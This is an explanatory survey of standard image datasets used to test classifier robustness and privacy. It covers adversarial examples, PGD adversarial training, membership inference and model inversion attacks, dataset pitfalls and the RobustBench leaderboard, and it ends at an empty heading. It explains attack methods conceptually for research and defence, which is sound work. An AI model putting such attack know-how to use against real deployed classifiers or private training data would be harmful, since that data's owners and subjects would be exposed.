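# Standard datasets for testing the robustness and privacy of image classifiers, and the risks of testing on imported data

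## What is measured, and on which datasets

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Developers build one by training a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Besides accuracy, researchers measure how easily small changes to a picture mislead the classifier (robustness) and how much the classifier reveals about the pictures used to train it (privacy). Most of this testing uses a few free image collections, such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and the scores depend heavily on which collection is used.

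### Accuracy and the generalisation gap

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The classifier computes one score per class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score.

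A dataset normally comes in two parts. Developers fit the classifier to the training set and hold back the test set, so that they test it on images not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they made sure no writer's digits appeared in both sets. Otherwise a good score might partly reflect familiarity with particular people's handwriting.

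The generalisation gap is accuracy on training images minus accuracy on unseen images. A classifier that labels every training image correctly but only 60% of test images has a gap of 40 percentage points. A large gap is the usual sign of overfitting, in which the network has memorised details of its training images instead of learning general patterns. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) treat any gap above 10 points as overfitting and call that threshold permissive. The gap also matters for privacy, because training images are easier to identify when the model behaves very differently on them than on other images.

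### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. Researchers measure the change in two main ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance.

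An attacker changes the pixels of a three-pixel grey image from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.53, 0.17 and 0.81. The ℓ∞ size of this change is the largest single difference, 0.03. The ℓ2 size is √(0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.0001), or about 0.044. The change is within a common ℓ∞ budget (ε) of 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If the attacker instead changed only the first pixel, from 0.50 to 0.90, both norms would equal 0.4, which is far over that ℓ∞ budget but within a common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In a full-sized image, a change can meet the ℓ∞ budget but exceed the ℓ2 one. Shifting all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. A robustness score therefore means little without both the norm and the value of ε.

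*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy formally. For an image x with correct label y, a change δ succeeds if it lies within the budget and the classifier's highest-scoring class for x + δ is no longer y. Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no δ succeeds. Nobody can try every δ, and exact methods do not scale to large networks, so testers run actual attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If it labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly before the attack and 5,500 afterwards, its clean accuracy is 90% and its measured robust accuracy is 55%.

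That 55% is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. A weak or badly tuned attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, which is why the field settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model completely. They take their budgets from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that no change within the budget should alter the correct label. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. They acknowledge that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since an attacker might rotate or recolour a picture instead.

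Robustness to common corruptions is a different property from robustness to attacks, although papers often report the two together. Corruptions are changes, such as blur and noise, that can occur without an attacker. They are usually visible and are not chosen to fool a particular classifier. The tester applies several types of corruption at several strengths and averages the accuracy over all of them. Robust accuracy, by contrast, aims at the worst case within a budget. A camera maker worried about fog and motion blur needs the average, but someone who expects a deliberate attack needs the worst case, which a corruption score does not measure.

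### Membership inference and model inversion

In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a given image was in a model's training set. Images in the training set are called members, and all others are called non-members. Membership can reveal private information. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, confirming that someone's record was in the training set discloses their diagnosis.

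*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the attacker can send images to the model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. The attacker also has some data similar to the training set. The attacker gives each image a membership score and declares it a member of the training set if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's loss, which measures how far its answer is from the correct label. Training lowers the loss on members, so an unusually low loss suggests membership. Stronger attacks add shadow models, which the attacker trains on the similar data to learn how members and non-members score.

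The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. In a test with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attack with a true positive rate of 2% at a false positive rate of 0.1% identifies 200 members and mislabels 10 non-members. Its overall accuracy is about 51%, barely better than guessing, but 200 of the 210 it labels as members are correct. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, so the true positive rate at a low false positive rate has become the standard measure.

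Even a low false positive rate adds up when members are rare. If p is the share of members among the images under test, the share of accusations that are correct (the precision) is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Jebreel and colleagues apply this to published results. One attack on CIFAR-100 had a true positive rate of 7.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When half the images are members, 98.65% of its accusations are correct. When only one in ten is a member, the figure drops to 89.02%. The rates also leave out which members the attack finds. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ran three attacks at the same false positive rate and found little overlap between the members that each detected.

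To run a membership inference test, the tester must know for certain which images the model was trained on (the members). *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of training each model on a random half of a dataset's training images and keeping the other half as non-members. Because the split is random, the only systematic difference between the halves should be that the model trained on one of them.

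Model inversion is an attack that reconstructs recognisable training content, such as a person's face, from a trained model. Against a face classifier, where each class is a person, the attacker picks a class and searches for an image that the model scores highly as that person. In membership inference, by contrast, the attacker already has an image and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Papers use the abbreviation MIA for both attacks, so readers have to check which one applies.

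### The conventional datasets

Eleven image datasets recur in this research. The image counts below include both training and test images. In the three face datasets, each class is one person.

| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | Classes | Origin | Customary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 28×28, grey | 10 | Handwritten digits from US census staff and high-school students | Quick first test of an attack or defence |
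| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 | 28×28, grey | 10 | Product photographs from the retailer Zalando | Harder substitute for MNIST |
| SVHN | 99,289, plus 531,131 extra | 32×32, colour | 10 | House numbers in Google Street View | Robustness on real-world digits |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 32×32, colour | 10 | Web photographs from the Tiny Images collection | Robustness and membership inference |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 32×32, colour | 100 | Other photographs from Tiny Images | Robustness and membership inference |
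| CINIC-10 | 270,000 | 32×32, colour | 10 | CIFAR-10 plus shrunken ImageNet photographs | Membership inference |
| GTSRB | 51,839 | Varies | 43 | German traffic signs | Traffic-sign recognition, membership inference |
| ImageNet (ImageNet-1K) | Over 1 million | Varies | 1,000 | Web photographs | Robustness on larger, more realistic images |
| CelebA | About 202,000 | 178×218 in the aligned version | About 10,000 | Photographs of celebrities | Model inversion |
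| FaceScrub | About 106,000 | Varies | 530 | Web searches for public figures | Model inversion |
| LFW | About 13,000 | 250×250 | Over 5,000 | News photographs | Face recognition, occasionally membership inference |

Papers on membership inference often also report results on Purchase-100 (shoppers' records) and Texas-100 (hospital patients' records), which contain tabular data, not images.

How a dataset was assembled affects what a score on it means. LeCun and colleagues built MNIST from two collections of handwritten digits held by the US standards agency NIST, one written by census employees and the other by students. NIST had intended the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, but the employees wrote much more neatly. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups in equal parts so that results would not depend on this difference. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf,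 2017) keeps MNIST's format but replaces the digits with front-view thumbnails of 70,000 fashion products, shrunk and converted to greyscale. It leaves out white clothes because they hardly showed against the pale background.

According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*, paid online workers transcribed the digits in SVHN (Street View House Numbers), and many of the cropped images still show parts of neighbouring digits at the sides. Hugging Face lists 39,209 training and 12,630 test images for GTSRB (the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark). Ng and Winkler's *A Data-Driven Approach to Cleaning Large Face Datasets* describes building FaceScrub by detecting faces in internet search results for public figures and discarding those of anyone else. Published counts for FaceScrub differ. Some give 141,130 faces of 695 people, while the table uses the smaller version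 of 530 people.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the 80 million pictures of Tiny Images, but Barz and Denzler point out in *Do we train on test data?* that they share neither images nor classes. For example, Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that CIFAR-10's "automobile" and "truck" classes both exclude pickup trucks, while CIFAR-100 has a separate class for them. Some published papers confuse the two datasets. Dodd and colleagues write that CIFAR-100 contains the same images as CIFAR-10 under finer labels, and *BlockDoor* (2024), a paper on watermarks in neural networks, calls CIFAR-100 an extension of CIFAR-10. A reader who believes the images are the same will attribute the lower scores on CIFAR-100 to finer labels on identical pictures, when the pictures differ and each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000.

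CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) combined all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32, then divided the total into equal training, validation and test sets. The added images fit their classes less well than the originals do, and the deer class includes some cows and goats. Each of the three sets contains 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the test set, these are all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and another 10,000 from CIFAR-10's training set. Someone who trains a model on CIFAR-10 and tests it on CINIC-10 is therefore testing partly on training images. In a membership inference test, those 10,000 training images would be members wrongly labelled as non-members.

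### Why these datasets became standard

These datasets became standard largely because they are convenient. Xiao and colleagues attribute MNIST's popularity to its small size, which lets researchers check an idea quickly, and to the ready-made functions for loading it in machine-learning libraries. Its use did not seem to be falling in 2017, even though researchers had called for the field to move on and the best classifiers already exceeded 99.7% accuracy. Attack toolkits also make the standard datasets easy to use. *AdvSecureNet* (Catal and Günther, 2024) presents a toolkit with MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet built in, so a user can start on any of those six without preparing data, although the toolkit also accepts a user's own images. The datasets are free to download, at least for research, but SVHN's licence rules out commercial use.

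Size matters even more for robustness and privacy than for ordinary accuracy, because the tests require so much computation. A common defence, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. On a single graphics processor, Catal and Günther needed about 5 minutes for one pass of it over CIFAR-10 and 240 minutes for one pass over ImageNet, and a full training run takes many passes. Membership inference multiplies the computation further, because the likelihood-ratio attack, one of the strongest, needs 32 to 256 shadow models, according to Jebreel and colleagues. Few academic groups can train 256 ImageNet models to test one. Darlow and colleagues suspect that the computation required is also why many researchers benchmark new networks on the CIFAR sets first.

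Once enough papers had used the same datasets, researchers had a further reason to keep using them, because new attacks need to be compared with older ones, and the older results are on CIFAR. Of the 61 attack-dataset pairings in the review by Jebreel and colleagues, 21 use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Jebreel and colleagues also point out a drawback of relying on these datasets, most of which are public and not sensitive. This helps others reproduce a result, but nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a certain photograph of a frog was in a training set. A high score on CIFAR-10 is evidence that a model leaks membership, but whether the leak would harm anyone depends on the data in a real application.

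### Where the dataset enters a score

The dataset affects a classifier's robustness or privacy score in several ways. The effect of image content is the easiest to isolate, because Fashion-MNIST has the same image size, number of images, number of classes and division into training and test sets as MNIST, but shows clothes instead of digits. Xiao and colleagues trained a support vector machine on each dataset and got 97.3% accuracy on the digits and 89.7% on the clothes.

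Shrinking a photograph discards information, and Darlow and colleagues consider a 32×32 version of ImageNet harder to classify than the original. But larger images give an attacker more values to adjust. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values, against 3,072 in a CIFAR image. The same ℓ∞ budget would therefore not be an equivalent test on ImageNet and CIFAR.

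The number of classes tends to change together with the number of training images per class, so their effects are hard to separate. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equally many images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes. Barz and Denzler trained a ResNet-110 network on each, and the error rate was 5.3% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. Privacy scores also vary between datasets. Jebreel and colleagues collected figures for one pioneering membership inference attack, with members and non-members in equal numbers, so that chance would give 50%. Of the images the attack labelled as members, 51.7% were correctly labelled on MNIST, 71% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. The same attack can therefore seem hardly to work or to work well, depending on the dataset.

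Larger and more varied training sets generally make membership harder to infer. Testers often train the target model on only part of the available images, because they need the rest for non-members and shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues argue that this practice causes overfitting and so exaggerates how well the attacks would work on a model in real use. The objection applies more strongly to CIFAR-100 than to MNIST, because halving a training set of 50,000 images handicaps a classifier with 100 classes.

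The choice of test images also affects the result. The first 5,000 images in MNIST's test file are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so a tester who saves time by using only the first 1,000 gets a better result than the full set would give. SVHN's 531,131 extra images are easier than its regular ones. Barz and Denzler searched the CIFAR sets for test images with an exact or near copy in the training set and found 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. ResNet-110 misclassified none of those images in CIFAR-10 and only 2.9% in CIFAR-100. When they replaced the copies with new pictures, average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, though the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Near copies also make a membership test less reliable, because a non-member with a near copy in the training set can look very much like a member. GTSRB is especially prone to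 this because its training images come in runs of 30 pictures of one physical sign, so a random split into members and non-members will put pictures of the same sign on both sides.

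## MNIST and CIFAR-10: one training method, two levels of robustness

By 2019 the best classifiers' clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differed by less than 3 percentage points, but their robust accuracy differed far more. Adversarial training, the most popular defence, gave 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a budget about a tenth as large. Later defences score higher on CIFAR-10. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested whether the images themselves could explain the difference. They altered the pixels of both datasets, kept the labels and trained new classifiers on the altered versions. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy changed by as much as 46 points, while clean accuracy under ordinary training changed by about 2. This was an early demonstration that robustness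 depends on the input data as well as the defence.

### How adversarial training works

The usual version of adversarial training comes from Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each batch of training images, the developer runs an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) against the network in its current state. The attack calculates, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves each value a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and repeats. The developer then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the altered images, using their correct labels. In symbols, training looks for the network weights θ that minimise the average, over training images x with labels y, of

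max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where L is the loss and δ is the attacker's change.

Ding and colleagues also used PGD for testing, with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 10 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack did not yet exist, and a stronger attack would probably lower their figures somewhat. Their own retrained classifiers reached 95.1% on MNIST and 43.2% on CIFAR-10, so the gap between the two datasets was slightly larger than in the published results they started from.

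### Two boundaries in a cube

Two problems can be equally easy without an attacker but differ greatly in difficulty with one, as a simple example shows. An image with d values between 0 and 1 is a point in a d-dimensional cube. Suppose that each value is drawn independently and uniformly from that range, and that there are two classes.

Under a one-pixel rule, an image belongs to class 1 if its first value is above 1/2. A classifier that applies this rule has no clean error. An attacker with budget ε can push the first value across 1/2 only if that value starts within ε of 1/2. This range has width 2ε, so the robust error (the share of images that the attacker can get mislabelled) is 2ε, or about 6% when ε is 8/255.

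Under a sum rule, an image belongs to class 1 if its values add up to more than d/2. A classifier that applies this rule has no clean error either. But the attacker can now shift all d values by ε in the same direction, which changes the sum S by dε. The attack fails only if S starts at least dε away from d/2. If a single value has variance σ², the sum has variance dσ², and Chebyshev's inequality limits how often S can be that far out:

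P(|S − d/2| ≥ dε) ≤ dσ² / (dε)² = σ² / (dε²).

A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the robust error is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For images of CIFAR-10's size (d = 3,072) and ε = 8/255, this bound is about 92%.

The true figure is even higher. Ding and colleagues use a variance of 1/4, but evenly spread values have a variance of 1/12, which raises the bound to 97%. By making thousands of very small pixel changes, the attacker can shift the sum by about 96, six times its standard deviation of 16, so practically every image is vulnerable.

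A reversible rearrangement of the images can turn the one-pixel problem into the sum problem. Clean error stays at zero because a classifier can undo the rearrangement and then apply the old rule, but robust error changes because different images now lie close to the boundary.

The cube is a poor model of real images, though. If images were spread evenly over it, there would be no gap between the classes, and Ding and colleagues calculate that any perfectly accurate ten-class classifier would be vulnerable on at least 94% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Photographs and digits occupy only a tiny part of the cube, so a classifier can draw its boundaries through the empty space.

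### Changing the pixels and keeping the labels

Ding and colleagues found a clear exception to the pessimistic result for the cube when they rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1. They trained a classifier with a certification method, which tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter the label the classifier gives an image. At ε = 0.3, the method certified all but 3.00% of the test images, and clean accuracy was 97.65%. On the original MNIST, it failed to certify 37.70%. An uncertified image is not necessarily vulnerable, because the proof may be too weak. PGD caused errors on far fewer than 37.70% of the original digits.

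Black-and-white digits are so easy to defend because, at ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and bring a white one down from 1 to no lower than 0.7. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 then recovers the original image exactly.

To make MNIST more like a photograph, Ding and colleagues smoothed it. They averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a small window and kept the larger of the average and the original value, which gives the strokes grey edges. To make CIFAR-10 more like MNIST, they saturated it, pushing each value x away from mid-grey with the formula

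sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

Level p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, higher levels push pixel values towards 0 and 1, and p = 1 pulls them towards grey. A separate classifier was trained and tested on each version.

| Dataset version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
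| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, window of 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed, window of 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, every value 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

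The budget is 0.3 for the MNIST rows and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 rows. Smoothing MNIST lowered robust accuracy by up to 12 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Saturating CIFAR-10 to level 16 nearly doubled its robust accuracy, while ordinary clean accuracy fell by 2 points. Only the highest levels of saturation destroyed enough information to make the pictures much harder to classify.

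One can object that the budget did not really stay the same. At level 8, two pixels with values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.17 and 0.83, so the difference between them more than triples while ε remains 8/255. The changes an attacker can make are therefore smaller relative to the contrasts that the classifier relies on. On this reading, the experiment shows that equal values of ε do not make equally hard tests on different datasets. This conclusion is less surprising than the one Ding and colleagues draw, but it leads to the same practical warning about comparing scores.

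Milder changes to the images also affect robustness. Gamma correction, a common brightness adjustment, raises each pixel value to a power γ. Ding and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.6 (brighter) to 1.4 (darker) on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers varied widely. Two sets of images of the same objects could therefore get different robustness scores because of lighting or camera settings, which matters when choosing ε for one's own images.

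Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but many more shades of grey, so it allows a check without artificial smoothing. Ordinary training gave 92.7% clean accuracy. Adversarial training reduced this to 81.2% and gave 65.3% robust accuracy, compared with 95.1% for MNIST's digits. Ding and colleagues then ran an edge detector over the clothing images, leaving only black-and-white outlines. Clean accuracy under ordinary training fell to 88.3%, but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%, which shows that a change to a dataset can make accuracy harder to achieve and robustness easier.

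### Image size and contrast

CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values as MNIST images, and the sum rule becomes more vulnerable as d grows, so image size might explain why classifiers are less robust on CIFAR-10. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by replacing each MNIST pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels. The resulting 56×56 images have 3,136 values, slightly more than CIFAR-10's 3,072. They proved that doubling the width this way exactly doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier. The ℓ2 size of the image also doubles, so relative to image size, that classifier is no easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained classifiers followed the same pattern.

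CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far easier to fool than classifiers of the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training, so the number of pixels cannot be the main reason for the gap between the datasets. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of the images. Neighbouring pixels in MNIST are nearly always alike, and the digits in a class vary in far fewer ways than photographs of dogs do.

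Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no detail, but real high-resolution photographs contain more. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) therefore shrank large pictures of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, each on a single size. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, even against adversarially trained networks. The mean squared change per pixel needed to fool one undefended seed classifier on 90% of images was a tenth as large at 400×400 pixels as at 64×64.

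So image size does matter when the subject of the pictures stays the same, but nobody has established why. Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples must exist in high dimensions if each class is spread widely enough through the cube of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the share of the cube occupied by real classes shrinks at least exponentially as the number of values per image grows. Because the classes are so concentrated, the theorem doesn't guarantee adversarial examples for these pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

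*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) tested the effects of image size and contrast on the robustness of classifiers without adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, shrinking the images to 14×14 generally made undefended classifiers more robust. On CIFAR-100, the original 32×32 size was best, perhaps because smaller images lack the detail needed to distinguish 100 similar classes. On ImageNet, undefended classifiers had at most 3.1% accuracy under attack at any size, too little to reveal a trend. When Pan and Zufelt compressed the images before classification to remove the attacker's changes, larger images usually gave better results at small attack budgets, but this advantage often disappeared at large ones.

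Contrast had a more consistent effect. When Pan and Zufelt halved the contrast of MNIST and retrained, clean accuracy stayed at about 98%, but accuracy under attack at ε = 2/255 was 7 to 8 points lower than at the other contrast settings. The gap grew to 33 points against a simple one-step attack at ε = 16/255. Halving the contrast halves the differences between pixels, so the same ε is twice as large relative to them. Doubling the contrast usually helped on the other datasets as well, though on CIFAR-10 it sometimes hurt at the largest ε.

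### Distances between classes

Perhaps CIFAR-10's classes lie too close together. If a cat image and a dog image differed by less than twice the budget, an attacker could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could label both correctly. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by finding the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images with different labels. It was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it was 0.094, after they set aside three duplicated or very noisy images.

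These distances are large enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that every two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each image to the class containing the closest image. If an attacker changes an image by less than r, the result is within r of the original and more than r from every image of any other class, so the label cannot change. Half the measured distance is 0.37 on MNIST and 0.106 on CIFAR-10, both above the budgets that Ding and colleagues used. However, the argument assumes that the classifier has access to every image in each class, when in practice it has only the training set.

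The distances between classes also don't explain why MNIST is easier. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, but at Ding and colleagues' budget of 0.3, the smallest distance is only about 2.5 times the budget. On CIFAR-10 it is almost 7 times the budget. CIFAR-10's classes are therefore farther apart relative to the budget, yet its robust accuracy is much lower.

Ding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with average ℓ2 distances. Robust accuracy tended to rise with the distance between classes, but they constructed exceptions. In one, they reduced the contrast of black-and-white MNIST until its classes were exactly as far apart as those of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was 98.6% on the black-and-white digits and 91.3% on the smoothed ones.

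They also ruled out the limits on pixel values as the explanation. A pixel at 0 or 1 can change in only one direction, so saturated images leave the attacker far fewer possible changes. But when they let the attacker go outside the range from 0 to 1, robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%.

### Learning to be robust from limited data

The measurements of Yang and colleagues suggest a different difficulty, that most of the robustness a network learns on CIFAR-10's training images does not carry over to new images. After adversarial training, their network withstood PGD on about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. On MNIST the corresponding gap was 2 to 3 points, at their smaller budget. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the CIFAR-10 gap. It raised the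 robust accuracy of the best defence they tried from 48.6% to 52.3%, but it did not help ordinary adversarial training.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) proved that a shortage of data can cause this problem. In their constructed example, each input has many large values, all +1 or −1, and one tiny value whose sign gives the correct label. The large values also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule, so knowing the label for one combination doesn't help predict the label for another. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny value and be right every time. A robust classifier can't, because an attacker can set that value to zero, so it has to learn the label for each combination of large values separately. The number of combinations doubles with each added value. For any size of training set, adding enough large values keeps average robust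 accuracy below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the total variation. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% test accuracy. Faint patterns that a robust classifier cannot use can therefore be very useful to an ordinary one. They also found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

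This is the best-supported account of why CIFAR-10 is difficult, but it does not prove why MNIST is easier. The two training sets are almost the same size, at 60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, so the explanation must be that robust digit recognition needs fewer examples. Ding and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Robust accuracy on MNIST stopped improving at about 27,000 training images, while on CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the full set. But nobody has derived the required number of examples from measurable properties of the images.

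The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test images but lowers robust accuracy on them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), a network with only ordinary training gained some robustness from a version of CIFAR-10 edited to favour patterns that small changes cannot easily erase. At the standard budget of 8/255, however, its robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

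The labels also affect robustness. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts. They trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object, so both groups saw the same kind of image. Robustness depended on both the task and the type of image. Their tests covered only undefended networks and a one-step attack, so the size of the effect under adversarial training remains unknown. Still, pixel values probably don't explain the whole difference in robustness between digits and photographs.

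### Why MNIST alone is not enough

A shortcut that helps classifiers resist attacks on MNIST is of little use on photographs. When Madry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST classifier, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each acting on one pixel at a time. These filters produced three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness. Cutting off faint values removes most of an attacker's changes to a black background. But when they built such filters in by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD still fooled the network on every test image.

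The shortcut may also make a classifier look safer than it is. PGD relies on how the loss responds to small changes, and a filter that ignores small changes can hide this response, a problem known as gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) links these filters to weakness against attacks that use only the classifier's final answer, although the number of filters did not consistently predict whether masking occurred. Masking could still account for part of a defence's score if the defence has been tested only with PGD on MNIST.

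The customary budget of 0.3 also depends on MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports trying to repeat the adversarial training with budgets up to 1.0, without success above 0.3. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no defence could work. At 0.1, there is little difference in robustness between defended and undefended networks on MNIST. One of Yang and colleagues' networks had 86% robust accuracy at that budget with no defence and 98% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 0.031, their undefended network scored 0%.

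Success on MNIST is weak evidence that a defence's robustness will carry over from training images to new photographs, which is where defences on CIFAR-10 lose most of their robust accuracy. A defence that fails on MNIST is probably not worth testing further. Researchers expect a claim that a defence works to be supported by results on harder images, and the RobustBench leaderboard ranks defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but not on MNIST.

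## The RobustBench leaderboard on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences against adversarial examples by testing them in the same way. Croce and colleagues set it up because the field had produced more than 3,000 papers and it was often unclear which defences worked. Developers usually tested their own defences with attacks they chose and tuned themselves, and many defences that looked strong failed once other researchers attacked them.

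### A fixed test for every entry

Each track fixes the dataset, the norm and ε. CIFAR-10 has separate tracks for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have only an ℓ∞ track. On the CIFAR datasets, the attacks run on all 10,000 test images. Attacking the 50,000 images that usually serve as ImageNet's test set would take too long, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and use the same ones every time.

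RobustBench excludes some defences, mainly because of gradient masking. If a network rounds its input, for instance, most tiny changes to the image do not affect the loss. The gradient (the loss's response to such changes) is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow even if adversarial examples exist. RobustBench therefore excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero. It also excludes networks with a random component, because they can label the same image differently from one run to the next. Finally, it excludes networks that run a search before classifying an image, because computing a gradient through the search is very difficult or takes a lot of computation.

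These rules would exclude some effective defences, such as those that protect classifiers of MNIST digits by rounding pixels to 0 or 1. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules could discourage research on the excluded defences, and plan to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for those defences.

Developers who want a place on the leaderboard must publish a paper and share the trained model. The organisers then run the attacks themselves. When they repeated the test with four different random seeds, robust accuracy varied by about 0.02 percentage points. Testing one medium-sized CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor.

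### How AutoAttack works

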